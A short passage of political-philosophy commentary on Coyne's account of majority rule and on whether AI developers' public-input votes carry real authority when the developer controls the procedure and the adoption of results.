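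A more practical reply is that a legitimate legislature doesn't need an endless series of earlier votes to justify its voting procedure. People can have reason to accept a decision they voted against if the procedure is fair and they have a reasonable chance of winning on other issues. Coyne notes that many philosophers defend majority rule in roughly this way, though some are sceptical. On this view, the rule doesn't have to be uniquely correct, so it is much easier to justify.

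The public's authority depends on the developer agreeing to be bound by the result, and Coyne finds that developers seldom make this agreement explicit. A company that picks the participants and the voting method, and then decides which results to adopt, keeps most of the authority. If it presents the outcome as the public's decision, it may appear to have passed on responsibility that it still has. Publishing the rule before collecting votes, along with a commitment to follow the result, would make this harder.
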